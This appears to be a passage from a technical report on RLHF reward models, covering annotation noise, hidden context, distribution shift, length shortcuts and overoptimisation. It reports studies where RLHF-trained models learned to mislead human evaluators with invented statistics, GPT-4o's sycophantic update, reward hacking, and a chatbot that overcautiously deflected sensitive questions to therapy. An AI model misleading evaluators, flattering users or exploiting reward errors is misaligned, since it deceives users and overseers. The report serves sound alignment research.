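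To check whether the annotations were at fault, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the validation pairs, which the reward models had not trained on. They sorted these pairs by preference strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original annotations on 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of a group near zero, and 16.4% of the weakest group. GPT-4 is an imperfect substitute for human judges, but in a separate comparison of model outputs it agreed with them 91% of the time, close to the 93% rate at which they agreed with each other.

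Wang and colleagues then split the training data into ten equal slices by preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest slices did worse than chance on the validation set. The next two slices produced models at about chance, and the remaining six produced useful ones. The highest slice did not produce the best model, apparently because its pairs were so easy that the model learned superficial patterns. When they flipped the labels in the two lowest slices, so that each rejected response became the chosen one, reward models trained on the same data did much better.

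The worse-than-chance results don't prove that the annotations are wrong, because they are partly built into the design. Preference strength measures how far an annotation departs from the pattern in the rest of the data. A new model trained on annotations selected for departing from that pattern will learn the reverse pattern, whether the annotators were careless or sincerely held a minority view. GPT-4's verdicts make carelessness more likely for many pairs, but GPT-4 and the reward models may simply reflect the majority's taste.

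Wang and colleagues tried several repairs on the full dataset. One was flipping the suspect labels. Another was label smoothing, which treats each suspect annotation as only probably correct:

$$\text{loss} = -(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the loss is lowest at $p = 0.9$, a score gap of 2.2, whereas the ordinary loss keeps rewarding a wider gap. They also tried a margin that asks for larger score gaps on pairs with stronger preferences.

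The ranking of the reward models depended on who had labelled the validation pairs. On the original validation set, the unrepaired model and the one with only the margin scored highest. On pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled, and on those where GPT-4 and the annotator agreed, their scores fluctuated and the repaired models were steadier. Someone who looked only at held-out accuracy on the original annotations would have rejected the repair.

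The repair also changed how PPO behaved when Wang and colleagues ran it without a KL penalty against each reward model. The KL divergence shot up late in training and fluctuated with the unrepaired model, but rose steadily with those trained on relabelled or smoothed data. Instability that looks like a failure of the optimiser can therefore come from the annotations. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with the repaired reward models clearly better on prompts that invited harmful answers, with a smaller gain on ordinary requests for help.

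### What one score does when people differ

Annotators sometimes disagree without anyone making a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's income, the instructions that day, or a lapse of attention. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. For the low-income minority, that information may determine whether they can afford college.

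In an invented example, 80% of users each lose 1 unit of value when an answer uses space to mention the grant, and the other 20% each gain 20. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units to the average user. But if everyone picks the answer that suits them, the answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by log 4, or 1.39. At the small $\beta$ that developers usually choose, the optimal policy would almost never mention the grant.

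If the minority's gain were 2 units instead of 20, leaving the grant out would be the better choice on average, yet every annotation would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm given only comparisons can always recover even the order of the average values, no matter how many it gets.

A reward model ranks responses by the Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against all the others. This ranking can differ from the majority's preference. Suppose 60 annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, while B beats C by 100 to 0, so A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 70%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison gives B the highest reward, 0.31 above A's. Without C in the dataset, A's reward would be 0.41 above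 B's.

A response that nobody ranks first can therefore decide which of the other two wins, and the scores depend partly on which other responses the developers sampled. The proof assumes unlimited data with every pair compared equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the Borda count gives voters a reason to lie. Annotators who guessed how their choices would be pooled could lower a rival response's score by pretending to dislike it.

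"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that annotators disagree about the response, or that different instructions lead to different judgments of it. The paper tests the method on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on this data does not receive the criterion used for each comparison. In one version of the method, hidden context, meaning factors that affect the judgments but are not given to the model, accounted for an estimated 11% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 23% on the harmlessness data, and 47% on the two combined.

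Mixing the data made the reward model more likely to score harmful responses above harmless ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, while one trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution cut the rate to 13.4% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

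The labels that Wang and colleagues flipped also came from HH-RLHF. Some of the annotations they called "incorrect" may be correct under one set of instructions and look wrong only when compared with annotations made under the other.

Researchers still disagree about how to treat disagreement between annotators. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote. They assume that each pair has a hidden true preference, estimate how reliably each annotator reports it, and give contested pairs less weight. This is sensible if the two dissenters were tired, but if they belonged to a group with different needs and consistently voted that way, the method would rate them as unreliable.

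### Tests with varied and personal preferences

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well reward models score responses when the best answer depends on the person asking. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the prompt itself makes the preference clear. Each of the 1,097 test items has four responses that differ in style, for instance in formality, length or technical detail, and four prompts, each of which makes a different response the right one. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery needs a different response from a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop.

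The best of 24 reward models ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest accuracy at picking the right response out of four was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often changed the ranking, and the model with the highest pairwise accuracy kept the same order across three phrasings only 58% of the time. The prompts contained the relevant information, so hidden context can't explain these errors. However, language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people checked only a fifth of the items, so some of the errors may come from artificial or debatable distinctions.

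*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,830 real questions, each with a list of what the asker wanted covered. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, a "chosen" one that met those wishes and a "rejected" one that avoided them. Human judges gave the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.7 out of five for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the asker's wishes. The chosen answers scored at least 4.8 on every measure. The highest benchmark score in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash itself.

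That figure needs careful interpretation because the reward models in the main test, like ordinary RLHF reward models, saw nothing about the user. They could still score above 50% because personal wishes overlap with general quality and the chosen answers were slightly better in general. Giving the reward models the user's past questions made them less accurate, but using a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely wishes restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score. Personal information helps only if the reward model can use it, and most have not been trained to do so.

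Ma and colleagues also ran PPO on a small language model with six of the reward models. The benchmark's ranking of the six correlated at 0.37 with the ranking of the resulting policies. This was a higher correlation than the older personal benchmarks they tried achieved, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only six reward models.

### When people approve of the wrong answer

Even if all the annotators agreed, their choices could differ from their considered judgement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with correct answers. In one, a language model picked between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its pick, and people had three minutes to decide whether that answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to test it.

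Wen and colleagues trained the models with PPO against three rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements that people made about similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they used a simple rule, whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because it resembled how their evaluators checked code.

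| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the first reward, people misjudged its answers on the reading task 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The model had become better at inventing plausible statistics and at arguing consistently for a false answer. The programs written after training were harder to read but passed the tests that people wrote for them.

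A faulty PPO implementation is an unlikely explanation. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The evaluators did not stop trying either, since programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code than on the original's. These rewards did well by the usual standard, because people who had no part in producing the training signal approved of the results more often. But the rewards did not track the judgments those people would have made with enough time and help.

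The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and set strict time limits. More time might have exposed many of the errors, but ordinary users often read an answer in much less than three minutes.

OpenAI had a similar problem on a far larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

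Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and trusted the users' reaction. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and added that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

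The feedback in this case came from real users, so replacing hired annotators with the public would not have prevented the problem. The contribution of the thumbs ratings is less certain, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, released several changes together, and published no experiment that removed them one at a time. It also did not say which reinforcement learning algorithm it used.

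### Whether the noise averages out

Defenders of reward models can reply that individual annotations don't need to be reliable. Suppose every annotator picks the worse response 30% of the time by accident. The better response still wins 70% of comparisons, so a reward model with enough data ranks it higher. With 101 independent annotations of one pair, the majority would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. A reward model rarely sees the same pair twice, but it can combine evidence from similar pairs.

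Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this. If hidden context affects each response independently and with the same distribution, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks responses by their average value. The results of Wang and colleagues also support the reply. They trained ten reward models on noisy annotations, and the good annotations outweighed the bad ones, since GPT-4 usually agreed with the models where they most strongly contradicted an annotator.

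Averaging annotations removes errors only when they are unrelated to the content of the response. The low-income students are always outvoted in the same direction, and confident arguments for false answers fool most people in the same way. The preference for longer answers is another shared error. More annotations of the same kind would make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. Errors that do average out probably account for much of the disagreement in ordinary datasets, but their share can't be measured from data with one annotation per pair.

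A better-designed dataset could settle whose preference the annotations record. Several annotators would judge each pair, and some would judge the same pairs again weeks later without seeing their earlier choices. If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, most disagreement is accidental and averaging will remove it. If they are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they want different things, and a single score will favour some of them. A sample of annotators would then judge the pairs once more with unlimited time and access to sources and working tests. If their choices shifted mostly in one direction, such as towards plainer or less agreeable answers, the original annotations would contain an error that more data of the same kind could not correct. The pairs should include responses from a policy already trained against the reward model,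 because Wen and colleagues found that such training made a policy's responses much more likely to fool people.

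## Why a reward model can score well on held-out data and still mislead

A reward model could mislead the policy even if every annotation matched a person's considered judgement. Developers usually measure held-out accuracy on comparisons set aside from the training data, so the test responses come from the same models as the training responses. PPO then changes the policy until it writes responses that those models would rarely or never have written. Researchers call this mismatch between a model's training data and the data it later judges distribution shift. In RLHF, PPO training itself causes the shift, and it moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

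### An invented example

In this invented example, a prompt has only three possible responses. A and B are ordinary answers, and C is a rare, bad answer that the reward model greatly overrates.

| Response | Probability under the reference model | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.495 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Suppose the reference model gives one of three responses, A, B or C, and we build a test set by drawing pairs of its responses and discarding any pair in which both are the same. About 96% of the remaining pairs compare A with B, and the reward model ranks all of these correctly. It ranks every pair containing C incorrectly, but those make up only about 4% of the test, so its accuracy is about 96%.

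To optimise the policy with the exact solution from earlier, we multiply each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its proxy reward, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1.

| Policy | Share of responses that are C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.763 | 0.744 | 96% |
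| Optimal at $\beta = 1$ | 3% | 0.851 | 0.764 | 87% |
| Optimal at $\beta = 0.5$ | 10% | 0.977 | 0.749 | 64% |
| Optimal at $\beta = 0.25$ | 49% | 1.463 | 0.488 | 10% |

The proxy reward rises throughout. True quality rises at first, because the policy mostly shifts from B to A, and then collapses as C becomes the most likely response. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, C would be nearly ten million times as likely as A. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses drops from 96% to 10% even though its scores have not changed. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) calls this reweighting exponential tilting and shows that it can amplify the errors in a learned reward.

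With three fixed responses, a real reward model would probably soon learn to score C low, because C would lose in 4% of the training pairs. But in real text, C stands for a type of response that may be far rarer. If C had a probability of one in 100,000, a dataset of 50,000 pairs would contain about one example of it. At that probability and $\beta = 0.05$, C would need a score of only 1.54, not 2.0, for the optimal policy to write it as often as A.

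### Why a low average error is no guarantee

The same reasoning gives a general result: a low expected error on the training data does not guarantee a good optimised policy. Suppose true quality lies between 0 and 1, and the reward model is exactly right about everything except one worthless response, which has quality 0 and probability $\delta$ under the reference model. Let its score be $1 + \beta\log(1/\delta)$. In the formula for the optimal policy its weight is then $e^{1/\beta}$, and the weights of all the other responses together can't exceed that. The optimal policy therefore writes the worthless response at least half the time. The average error on data drawn from the reference model, however, is only

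$$\delta\,\big(1+\beta\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the worthless response needs a score of 1.69, and the average error is less than two millionths. As $\delta$ shrinks, the average error goes to zero, but the policy stays just as bad. So no fixed limit on the average error rules out a bad policy.

The result requires a bad response that is rare in the data but still possible for the policy, and an optimiser that reaches the optimum. It is a worst case because it puts the error where it does the most harm. Training produces errors in other ways, and the result doesn't show how often they affect a terrible response. PPO also reinforces only the responses it samples, so it might never sample one with a probability of one in a million.

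If no score is wrong by more than $\eta$, the policy optimised for the learned reward comes within $2\eta$ of the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective. A low average error also limits the largest error when every response has a reasonable probability in the data, because no single error can exceed the average error divided by the smallest probability. This bound is useful when there are only a few possible responses, but not for text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ responses of 20 tokens, and most have practically no chance of appearing in any dataset.

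The weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$, matters here as much as the data. A lemma in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds how much the optimal policy for the true reward can differ from the optimal policy for the learned reward. Responses sampled from the true-reward policy are more likely under that policy than under the learned-reward policy by a factor that averages at most the square of the mean of $e^{|\text{error}|/\beta}$, ignoring any constant shift in the scores. For errors of 0.1 in either direction, the bound is 1.2 at $\beta = 1$ but 55 at $\beta = 0.05$. With a small $\beta$, seemingly negligible errors can therefore lead to large differences between the policies.

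Theorists call the data's part in this problem coverage. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) measures it by the chi-squared divergence between the optimised policy and the reference model, which is large when the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely writes. The average error on the policy's own responses is at most the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. In the invented example, this multiplier is 1.05 at $\beta = 1$, where the original test is still a good guide, and 5.0 at $\beta = 0.25$.

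### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

Reward models can lose accuracy on responses unlike their training data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested an open reward model on the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. The model ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly when everything was in English. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when the source texts were translated into French, Spanish or German, and to 65.7% when the summaries were translated instead. Unfamiliar responses reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did, which is a problem for RLHF because optimisation changes the responses.

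The reward model's confidence also differed from its accuracy, by an average of 14.5 percentage points in English and 20.0 with translated summaries. Randomly inserting, deleting and replacing a few words in the summaries made accuracy fall faster than confidence, and confidence dropped to match only when the text was badly garbled. The reward model was therefore most overconfident just outside its training data, where a policy is likely to go first.

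PPO doesn't make a policy translate its answers or insert random words into them, and LeVine and colleagues say the random words don't represent any real shift. Machine translation may also have changed which summary was better. The experiment shows which kind of change a reward model is sensitive to, but not how much accuracy it would lose during a PPO run.

### Identically trained reward models that disagree

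Reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree on some responses because the comparisons don't determine the score of every response. Researchers call it underspecification when a dataset allows many equally good solutions that behave differently on new data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found this problem in language models that differed only in their random seed, which relied on shortcuts such as stereotypes to substantially different degrees.

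The best evidence about reward models comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?* At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the usual test barely distinguished them.

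Eisenstein and colleagues then used one reward model to pick the best of several responses and scored that pick with the others. Reward models from a different pretrained copy gave it much lower scores than those from the same copy did, and larger models did not close the gap. With 16 candidates, two reward models from different copies picked different responses more than half the time. During RLHF, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses increasingly diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

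Choosing different winners may be harmless, because several of the 16 candidates could be equally good. The lower scores are more worrying because they suggest that part of the apparent improvement is specific to the reward model that picked the winner. Agreement between reward models wouldn't prove the scores right, since models trained on the same comparisons can share the same mistakes, which also limits what an ensemble of them can fix.

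*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) reports starker disagreement among ten reward models trained with the same data and settings. Across four benchmark datasets, the variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged more than 4, so scores typically differed by about two points. In the Bradley-Terry model, a two-point gap between two responses means odds of more than seven to one that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Some of the variation could be harmless, because each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. But the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores also varied across reward models, which such a constant can't explain.

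The ten reward models were not fully independent, because they shared a base. Banerjee and Gopalan partly trained one reward model, froze everything except its last layer, and attached nine more last layers with 2,048 weights each. Sharing a base normally makes reward models agree more, so fully separate models might disagree more than these did. But training a last layer on a frozen base is logistic regression, which tends towards the same best fit from any starting point, so some of the measured disagreement may come from stopping training before the layers converged. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also uses ten last layers on a shared base, so it has the same weakness.

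They also ran PPO on GPT-2, a small language model, and scored the resulting policies with a larger reward model. Ordinary PPO raised the average score from 0.19 to 0.34, but the standard deviation across policies was about 0.24, larger than the gain. An unstable optimiser or differences between the reward models could produce this spread. The reported figure combines both sources, so it can't show how much each contributed.

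### Length as a shortcut

Reward models differ from one another because of their random seeds, but shortcuts can mislead all of them in the same way. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with quality in the training data but isn't quality itself. The best-studied shortcut is length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined PPO on three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared long answers to questions; Stack, where upvotes ranked technical answers; and RLCD, where a language model generated better and worse chatbot replies.

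To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, one study sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after PPO within each band. If PPO had only made responses longer, the reward within each band would have stayed the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
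| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Held-out accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, length accounted for almost the entire gain, with only 2% due to anything else. The 2% figure is uncertain because few responses before PPO were as long as those after it, so there was little to compare within each length band. With a stronger KL penalty, which limited length, the share not due to length was still only 15%.

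Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a simple formula that was highest at a chosen target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as those trained with the learned reward. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models judged the answers, and they may favor long ones. But that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT, taking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the length-only PPO run (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48% of comparisons. PPO must have changed something besides length, perhaps because the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition. A good win rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy learned anything beyond length from the learned reward, though these results don't prove that it learned only about length.

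Changes to PPO, such as a stronger KL penalty or leaving out long responses, reduced the growth in response length but never stopped it, and some kept the reward from rising at all. The reward models appear to have contributed. The data only slightly favored longer answers, but the reward models' scores were strongly correlated with length among responses to the same prompt, at 0.72 on WebGPT. During training, the reward models gave the two responses in most pairs nearly equal scores. When they scored one much higher, it was usually the longer one, even when that was the wrong choice.

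Balancing the data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On Stack, PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length.

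### Rewording that preserves meaning

A reward model that judges content should rank two responses the same way after changes that don't affect their content. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten leading reward models by altering RewardBench, a public benchmark on which the best reward models reach 95% accuracy or more. The 28 alterations included paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code.

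In all the benchmark's mathematics questions, the correct response gives its answer in a box, and the incorrect one gives it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. At least some of its earlier accuracy had come from recognising the box. Held-out accuracy couldn't reveal this, because the held-out questions had the same formatting difference.

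Among the seven reward models that output a score directly, the most accurate one on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations. Some alterations are plainly unfair, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program. But even ordinary paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of a reward model trained for the study in the standard way, by about 5 points on chat and on reasoning, and 12 on safety. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning slightly.

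Researchers trained a second reward model with an extra penalty for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. Its accuracy was lower than the first model's on the original chat questions (90.5% compared with 93.6%) but higher on altered versions of them (82.6% compared with 78.3%). When each reward model chose the best of 64 responses, a language-model judge preferred the second model's choices, so the original benchmark had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

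### Preferences from another source

The cases so far changed the responses but kept the same standard for ranking them. That standard may also change. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same thing. The paper mainly studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one, but it also trained large models on the original labels.

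One 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3% on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons and 61.0% on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Part of this 18-point drop is due to disagreement among annotators, which makes the Anthropic data hard for any reward model to predict. The same model trained directly on the Anthropic data reached 72.6%, so the loss from training on HelpSteer3 instead was about 12 points. The average loss across all pairs of datasets was 5.2 points. Using a small model's labels in the standard way added only about one more point, so most of the loss would remain even with perfect labels.

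Training on a different dataset didn't always lower the test score. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.3% when trained on that dataset's own comparisons, but 92.6% and 96.5% when trained on two others.

Le and colleagues can't say which difference between the datasets causes the losses. The preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the Anthropic data. The prompts, annotators and instructions also differ, so a reward model might appear to fail on the Anthropic data only because the Anthropic annotators wanted something else.

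### What a test of generalisation would need

A useful test would need responses from policies trained against the reward model, saved at several KL divergences from the reference model. Random samples from the reference model would not be enough. If C in the invented example had a probability of one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random pairs would have only a 2% chance of including it, but a policy that had learned to exploit C would produce it constantly. Evaluators should also examine the highest-scoring responses especially closely, because optimisation favours them.

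People would then have to compare these responses under the same instructions as the original annotators. If the instructions changed too, a drop in accuracy could mean either that the reward model had failed or that the standard had changed, as in the comparison between HelpSteer3 and the Anthropic data. Some pairs should match in length and format, so that a reward model can't succeed through those shortcuts. The evaluation should measure the size of the errors as well as the ranking, because at a small $\beta$ the optimal policy depends heavily on how far apart the scores are.

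A cheaper check requires no new annotations. As Eisenstein and colleagues recount, Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons in two and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one and scored it with the other. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. The check probably understates the problem, because both reward models had the same pretraining and are likely to share errors. Separately pretrained reward models would make the check stricter, though they would still learn any shortcut that the annotations encourage.

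The test should also cover more than one training run, since a reward model may seem to work only because one policy never produced the outputs it scores wrongly. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned rewards to train new policies from random starting points in simple simulated environments and control tasks, and found that the rewards could fail. A similar test for a language model would freeze the reward model and train several new policies against it, with different seeds and optimisers, before asking people to judge the results. Even then, a good result would hold only up to the largest KL divergence those policies reached.

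## How far a policy can be optimised before its quality falls

In the invented example of responses A, B and C, true quality peaked under a moderate KL penalty and collapsed under a weak one. The example gave the true qualities, which no developer has. To find the peak for a real policy, someone has to judge its responses at several stages of optimisation. Researchers have done this on a small scale with human judges and on a larger scale with a second reward model instead.

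### What people found

Stiennon and colleagues found that summary quality rose and then fell as they weakened the KL penalty. They measured quality by having annotators compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. One of the policies had moved 250 nats from the reference model.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* shows how bad overoptimised summaries can get. In one Reddit post, a 28-year-old asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The overoptimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", though the post mentions no such reasons, and ends in swearing. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones, so quality seems to have peaked near the top of the range of scores for human-written summaries.

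Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n with n up to 2,048, which is 6.6 nats from the reference model. They report that best-of-n and PPO summaries with the same average reward were about equally good, even though the PPO policies had moved further from the reference model. If PPO itself had been damaging the summaries, they should have been worse than the best-of-n ones. The similar quality suggests that the reward model caused the decline, but the paper doesn't include the data behind this comparison.

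In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot for overoptimisation without paying for new annotations. They ran the split-data test described earlier, in which a second reward model checks the one used for PPO, on policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In the run they describe most fully, the two reward models' scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimisation than smaller ones. Since the test misses errors that the two reward models share, the policy may have begun to exploit such errors well before 150,000 samples.

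Bai and colleagues also had annotators compare snapshots of a later policy. The annotators found large improvements during training, but smaller ones than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because the predictions came from single replies added to existing conversations, while the annotators held whole conversations with the policies. A shortfall against the predicted score is therefore not enough to show overoptimisation.

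An earlier version of the chatbot was over-optimised on some prompts and under-optimised on others. It answered almost any sensitive question by urging the user to seek therapy or professional help. Its harmlessness scores were already at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the range for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, so the policy ran out of real improvements in harmlessness before it ran out of them in helpfulness. A single curve averaged over all prompts would hide this difference.

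### A simulated judge

Plotting a smooth curve requires a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model instead of human annotators. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores during training.

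They measured distance from the starting policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues had noticed that reward rises roughly in a straight line with $d$, and explained why. For a small change to the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to the change, so reward should grow in proportion to $d$.

The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that a different formula fitted the gold reward for each method:

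$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

This report writes the paper's coefficients α and β as $a$ and $b$, because β already stands for the weight of the KL penalty. Each method has its own fitted values. Roughly, $a$ is the initial rate at which optimisation improves quality, and $b$ determines how soon the improvement wears off.

The peak is where the slope is zero. The slope is $a - 2bd$ for best-of-n and $a - b - b\log d$ for PPO, so the peaks are at $d = a/(2b)$ and $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ respectively.

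| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$, or twice the peak distance | $e^{a/b}$, or 2.7 times the peak distance |

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

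With illustrative coefficients of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-n peaks at a gold reward of 1 when $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about $n = 148$ samples per prompt. The gain disappears at $d = 4$, or 16 nats, but reaching that point would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Best-of-n is therefore more likely to waste computation than to ruin a policy completely.

Nothing similar slows PPO, and its peak is harder to predict. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the PPO formula peaks at $d = 2.7$, or 7.4 nats. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 moves the peak to $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats. The same change would move the best-of-n peak only from 1 nat to 1.6 nats. A modest error in estimating $b$ can therefore put a PPO run far from its best stopping point.

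The best-of-n formula is better supported than the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, where it still predicted the gold reward well. They chose the PPO formula after trying several others, and they note that it probably fails near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models did better. For PPO, $a$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while $b$ fell steadily as size increased, so a larger reward model mainly postponed the decline. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a large difference, but repeating the same ones four times made none.

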